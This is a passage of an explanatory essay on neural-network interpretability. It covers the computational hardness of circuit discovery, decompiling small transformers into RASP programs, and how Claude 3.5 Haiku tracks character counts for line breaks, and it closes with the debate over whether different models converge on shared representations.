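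Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the problem remains hard for shallow networks and that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Finding the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output is also hard, as is finding units that every working circuit needs.

Similar results exist for simplified models of biological circuits. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that even a roughly minimal circuit can be extremely hard to find. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that this difficulty would remain even if neuroscientists overcame all their other obstacles. They connect the problem to the dispute over whether the study of minds should start from their parts or their functions.

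An investigator can quickly reach a more modest goal, which is to find a circuit that works for a given input and contains at least one unit it can't do without. One way is to remove units in a fixed order until the output changes, then put the last one back. In the light network, with both switches up, removing S first turns on the light. The investigator learns that S is essential but still has all four units, including some that aren't needed. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why popular automated methods, which also remove one part at a time, often find useful circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on other inputs.

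These theorems show that no fast method works for every network unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Trained networks might be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far counts against it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees about the circuits they find.

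The theorems also concern a narrower task than explanation. Nanda and colleagues noticed waves, guessed an algorithm and tested it, without looking for the smallest set of units that could add. The result was a few lines of trigonometry that described hundreds of units. The hardness results therefore count most against a purely bottom-up search for circuits. They apply less to investigators who begin with a good hypothesis, although they don't guarantee that anyone will think of one.

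### Turning trained networks into programs

A more ambitious method produces an algorithm directly, as a program that people can read. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) converts trained transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions in the input, another averages the information there, and a third transforms the result at each position.

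The method first translates the whole network into a version of this language. The translation is exact if simpler, fixed calculations can replace all of the network's rescaling steps without changing its behaviour. The program can be very long, because it has separate lines for every route that information could take. Software then removes whatever has little effect on the network's answers and, where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations such as "find the matching symbol".

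Huang and colleagues tried this on a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string. The first translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the final program had three. The program calculates each letter's share of the string and chooses the letter with the largest share. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and also ended with three. The two networks had very different wiring but used the same procedure.

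Another network copied strings in which no symbol appeared twice. Its program searches the original string for the symbol it has just written, then copies the next one. A circuit diagram would need connections to every position where that symbol might be, and a longer string would need a new diagram. The program describes the same rule for strings of any length, which makes it an algorithm rather than a list of parts.

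The networks had one, two or four layers and represented each symbol with 16 to 256 values. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a conversion as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The tasks included algorithms, such as sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules (for example, all strings of correctly nested brackets).

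| Type of task | Successful conversions among networks that handled longer inputs | Successful conversions among networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The method therefore succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks, or 17 of the 22 where a network had learned something that worked on longer inputs. This is good evidence that small transformers often learn short, readable procedures. But a program with 90% agreement can miss some of what a network does, and researchers chose which standard operations the software could use. The method also doesn't remove the identifiability problem. For a harder copying task, Huang and colleagues extracted two quite different programs from different networks. One looks up combinations of three symbols, and the other uses only selecting and averaging.

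Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model, which learns many tasks at once. Huang and colleagues think such a model is unlikely to reduce to one simple program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

The failures may also be informative. A network that can't handle longer inputs may rely on a collection of special cases, in which case it has no short program to find. Huang and colleagues checked whether it was too strict to require these programs to match the networks on long inputs. When they considered only the lengths used in training, they could convert some of the networks. They still couldn't convert others, even though those networks performed well at those lengths.

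## A language model's weights: learned structure and the rule that produced it

The transformers that Huang and colleagues converted into programs each did one small task. A language model picks up many abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text. Someone who wants to explain it can examine the chip it runs on, the program that defines its architecture, or its weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of its connections.

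### The chip, the program and the weights

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 language models from eight families on one graphics card and asked them the same 800 questions. The worst model got 24.5% right and the best 70.9%, so the card's circuits can't explain the difference. As with the phone, the hardware does set limits. Each weight took two bytes, so the largest of these models, with 14 billion weights, needed about 28 of the card's 32 gigabytes. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 144 gigabytes, so Usama and Chang ran one on two bigger cards of another type.

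The program that runs a language model is short. It specifies how many layers the network has and which operations each layer performs, in what order. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the same program produces gibberish.

| Part | What someone could learn from it | What happens if someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | How large a model fits and how fast it can run | Another suitable chip gives almost the same output |
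| Program | Which operations the network performs, and in what order | The old weights usually no longer work |
| Weights, with the program | Everything the model would do with any input, but in a form nobody can simply read | The model has different knowledge and abilities |

The weights are both stored data and a wiring diagram. Consider a unit with two inputs, weighted 0.5 and −2. The chip fetches these two numbers from memory and multiplies them by the inputs. As parts of the network, the same numbers are a weak excitatory connection and a stronger inhibitory one. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the unit receives 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 0 under either description. A weight of 0 is equivalent to no connection.

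A weight is therefore part of a data structure in a description of the chip, and part of a circuit in a description of the network the chip simulates. The phone argument is right about the chip, because the chip's schematic omits the weights. But those weights form a wiring diagram of the network, including the connection strengths that maps of brains usually lack.

We can have this diagram without knowing what the model's data structures are. The weights are rows and columns of numbers, without the headings that Brooks's tables had. Some of what the model keeps track of, such as how far it has got along a line of text, is in the activations rather than the weights. Activations are the temporary values that the units take while processing a particular text. The weights determine how the network computes those values, much as the adding machine's construction determines how its rockers move.

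### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining the recipe that produced the weights. The recipe consists of the architecture, the objective (what training rewards) and the learning rule, each of which fits into a few equations.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the weights have a short description, because much of what the weights record has none. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have written many books of advice. Much everyday knowledge is also hard to shorten. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. No principle implies these facts, so a brain or a network has to learn them from the world. They add that when researchers tried to shrink networks that classify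 photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand the smaller networks either.

They also reject a comparison with gases. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They therefore think neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work. The answer should be shorter than a description of how the trained brain works, since human DNA contains at most about six billion bits and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

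Like Lichtman's comparison of the brain to a dictionary, this argument is more convincing about facts than about procedures. A model may need millions of weights to store facts about balloons and other objects, yet retrieve them all in the same simple way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that when a small network suddenly stops relying on memorised examples, measures of its complexity typically fall. Some training therefore makes a network easier to compress.

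The recipe is also an incomplete explanation. It includes a huge collection of training data, which Lillicrap and Kording admit nobody can convey to another person in a straightforward way, and it can't explain why a particular model gave a particular wrong answer.

### One learning rule, many computations

Adam Marblestone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished learning rules from computations, which people often confuse, in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). A learning rule changes a circuit over time, while a computation is what the circuit does with its input at a given moment. Artificial networks usually have a single learning rule, backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This rule can produce a huge number of computations.

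The same could be true of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which looks similar all over. Marblestone thought it more plausible that all its areas share a learning rule than that they all perform the same computation, and more plausible still that they share only a way of communicating. Even if intelligence depended on 20 or 30 basic processes, he would call that a small number, because researchers could hope to understand them all.

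In a later essay in the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about training signals, which determine what a network learns to do. He draws on Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has two main parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the signals that train the first. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in which a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types were in the innate part. We would expect this if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there, but it doesn't show what the instructions are.

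If the theory is right, wiring diagrams may be more useful for finding the training signals than for reading what an animal has learned. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body. A wiring diagram can show which compartment each kind might train, but researchers would need recordings to find out when these neurons fire.

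### Building a brain-like program without understanding a brain

Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that we may not need to explain a circuit's full mechanism to reproduce what it does. The crab's stomach circuit has a very complicated mechanism, but he could produce a rhythm with one line of code. He expects such cases to be common because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so there should be an understandable reason why a circuit is useful.

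Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because researchers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, such as conversation and invention. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or might help in a situation that arises once in five generations. A commenter objected that Byrnes was using "key operating principles" to mean algorithms in people but molecular details in worms. The post now clarifies that explaining an identifiable set of behaviours is feasible but explaining everything a nervous system evolved to do is not, which makes the claim more believable but less surprising.

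Language models support part of his argument. Engineers built systems that can hold a conversation without knowing how the weights make this possible, so building a system can be easier than understanding it. But the engineers wrote a learning method, and the model acquired its abilities through training rather than from code written for each one. This success is therefore better evidence that people can understand a learning method than that they can understand what it produces.

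### How a language model counts characters

Researchers who want to explain the learned content reply that a language model is much easier to investigate than a brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that researchers can measure, repeat and alter every part of a model's training and operation, although they don't yet agree on an overall framework. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used this access to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks.

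Suppose a document limits each line to 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. People can see this at a glance, but the model receives text as a list of code numbers for words and parts of words. It has to work out how long the earlier lines were, how many characters the current line has and how long the next word will be.

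Gurnee and colleagues wrapped a range of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model generally predicted the line breaks correctly. The researchers averaged its internal activity for each character count from 1 to 150, producing 150 points in a high-dimensional space. Just six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation among the points, which lay in order along a twisting curve.

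A curve is a good compromise because it separates neighboring counts using few dimensions. On a straight line, 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart unless the line was extremely long, and giving every count a separate direction would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten "features", patterns of activity that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three are active at once, and together they give the position on the curve. The fly's compass similarly stores a heading as a position on a ring.

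Another curve represents the line width. A part of the network called an attention head compares the two curves by rotating one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A close match then means the end of the line is near. One such head gives almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases, much as the adding network combined several frequencies.

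To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next, but changed little elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Their explanation also led them to a way to cause errors in the model's predictions. Some of the heads that normally look back to the previous line break also respond to a pair of @ signs, which marks positions in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting this pair into the "aluminum" example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mainly pairs used in code. This error seems hard to predict from the architecture, objective and learning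 rule alone.

The way Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism is relevant to Green's problem with the hash table. They first tried to test for quantities they had come up with themselves, but made little progress because they hadn't thought to separate the line's width from the current count. Software that searches for recurring patterns without labels then gave them the clue, though they still had to vary the line widths systematically to find out what the patterns meant. Low-level data can therefore suggest a variable that investigators hadn't considered, at least when they know the task and can control the input.

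The result shows that one ability has a fairly short description, not that the whole model does. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model determines a width from several earlier lines, and they say their success is not yet a general method.

A later experiment suggests that the curve is only part of the explanation. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variation. They adjusted the model so that its activity followed an ideal spiral more closely, without training it on correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved spiral into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training towards the spiral must have changed something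 else that matters, and copying a different small set of dimensions recovered much of the improvement.

Todd and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Llama questions such as which month is four months after June. Earlier research had found that Llama treats June as 6, adds 4 and represents the sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than in a single cycle of 12. Training the model towards perfect cycles raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved cycles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%.

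### Whether different models represent things alike

Two companies' models count characters in a similar way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader similarity in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks grow, even those trained on pictures and those trained on text converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's ideal forms.

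One test uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then use a language model to find the ten captions represented most similarly to that photograph's caption, and count how many belong to the ten photographs. Other tests compare the whole arrangement of items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can look more alike by chance. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of items rise when a model has many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues measured these effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture. Correcting for chance lowered the correlation between a language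 model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the whole arrangement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. A vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten in a collection of 1,024 items, but 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars. In a large one, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement between two vision models did not fall this way, so the larger collection alone can't explain the drop.

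*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which items a model links from how far apart it places them. The paper joins all the items into one network using the shortest possible total length of links, and finds that more capable models increasingly agree on the links but much less on their lengths. It presents this as evidence that models agree on the whole arrangement. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test.

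Shi and colleagues also found that the trend in overall similarity can remain after correcting for chance if researchers compare fixed layers instead of picking the best match, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question. They attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict the tests are. Looking for matches among the ten nearest neighbours is a far stricter test with 15 million items than with 1,024, and when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed stable. There is therefore good evidence for shared broad categories but only weak evidence for a shared detailed arrangement of pictures and text.

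Models that all process text can have more similar representations. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes software that learns to translate one model's representations of texts into another's without seeing any text represented by both. For one pair of models, it picked out the right text from about 8,000 in 99% of cases. That would be impossible if the two models' representations had little in common.

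Architecture still makes a difference. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with Mamba, a design that processes text in sequence without attention, and finds that the overall shapes of their representations differ substantially, though words have similar neighbours in both. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites a comparison in which transformer and Mamba models trained on the same data shared many features and circuits.

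Usama and Chang's results make such agreement harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, their language models had an average similarity of 0.875 in the layers before one could detect whether the answer would be correct, but only 0.274 in the later ones. The models were also more alike on questions that most got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture and the questions rather than from training. The scores are probably inflated, because the models have more dimensions than there were questions (800) and Usama and Chang did not use Gröger and colleagues' correction. But that alone doesn't explain why similarity fell in the later layers.

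### Similar patterns that not every model can use

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows why models that share a pattern may not share a representation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues examined how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999 and found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model they tried. The same cycles appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

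Fu and colleagues then trained three networks of about 300 million weights on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from each network's representation of it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a newer sequential design scored 78. An LSTM, an older sequential design, did no better than guessing. Its ten-number cycle was stronger than the transformer's, but other variation among the numbers obscured it. When Fu and colleagues added connections that let information skip layers, the classifier could read the last digit from the LSTM's representations too.

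So the training text can produce the same pattern in many networks, but the architecture affects whether the pattern takes a form that the rest of the network could easily use. Representation therefore depends partly on the circuit, though it may be independent of most of the circuit's details, as the lobster's rhythm is. If models with different weights represent a character count on the same kind of curve, someone who has studied one model can predict what to look for in another. They could not make that prediction from a list of either model's weights.

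Two models whose representations agree perfectly could still use different algorithms. The clock and pizza networks, for example, both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. Agreement also wouldn't establish what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence can't settle this without a further criterion, and suggests looking at the tasks for which a model uses its representations. The character count meets that criterion better than any similarity score does, because changing the count changes where the model ends the line. Researchers could extend the test to two models by translating the count from Claude's format into Llama's and checking whether Llama then ends the line where Claude would have.
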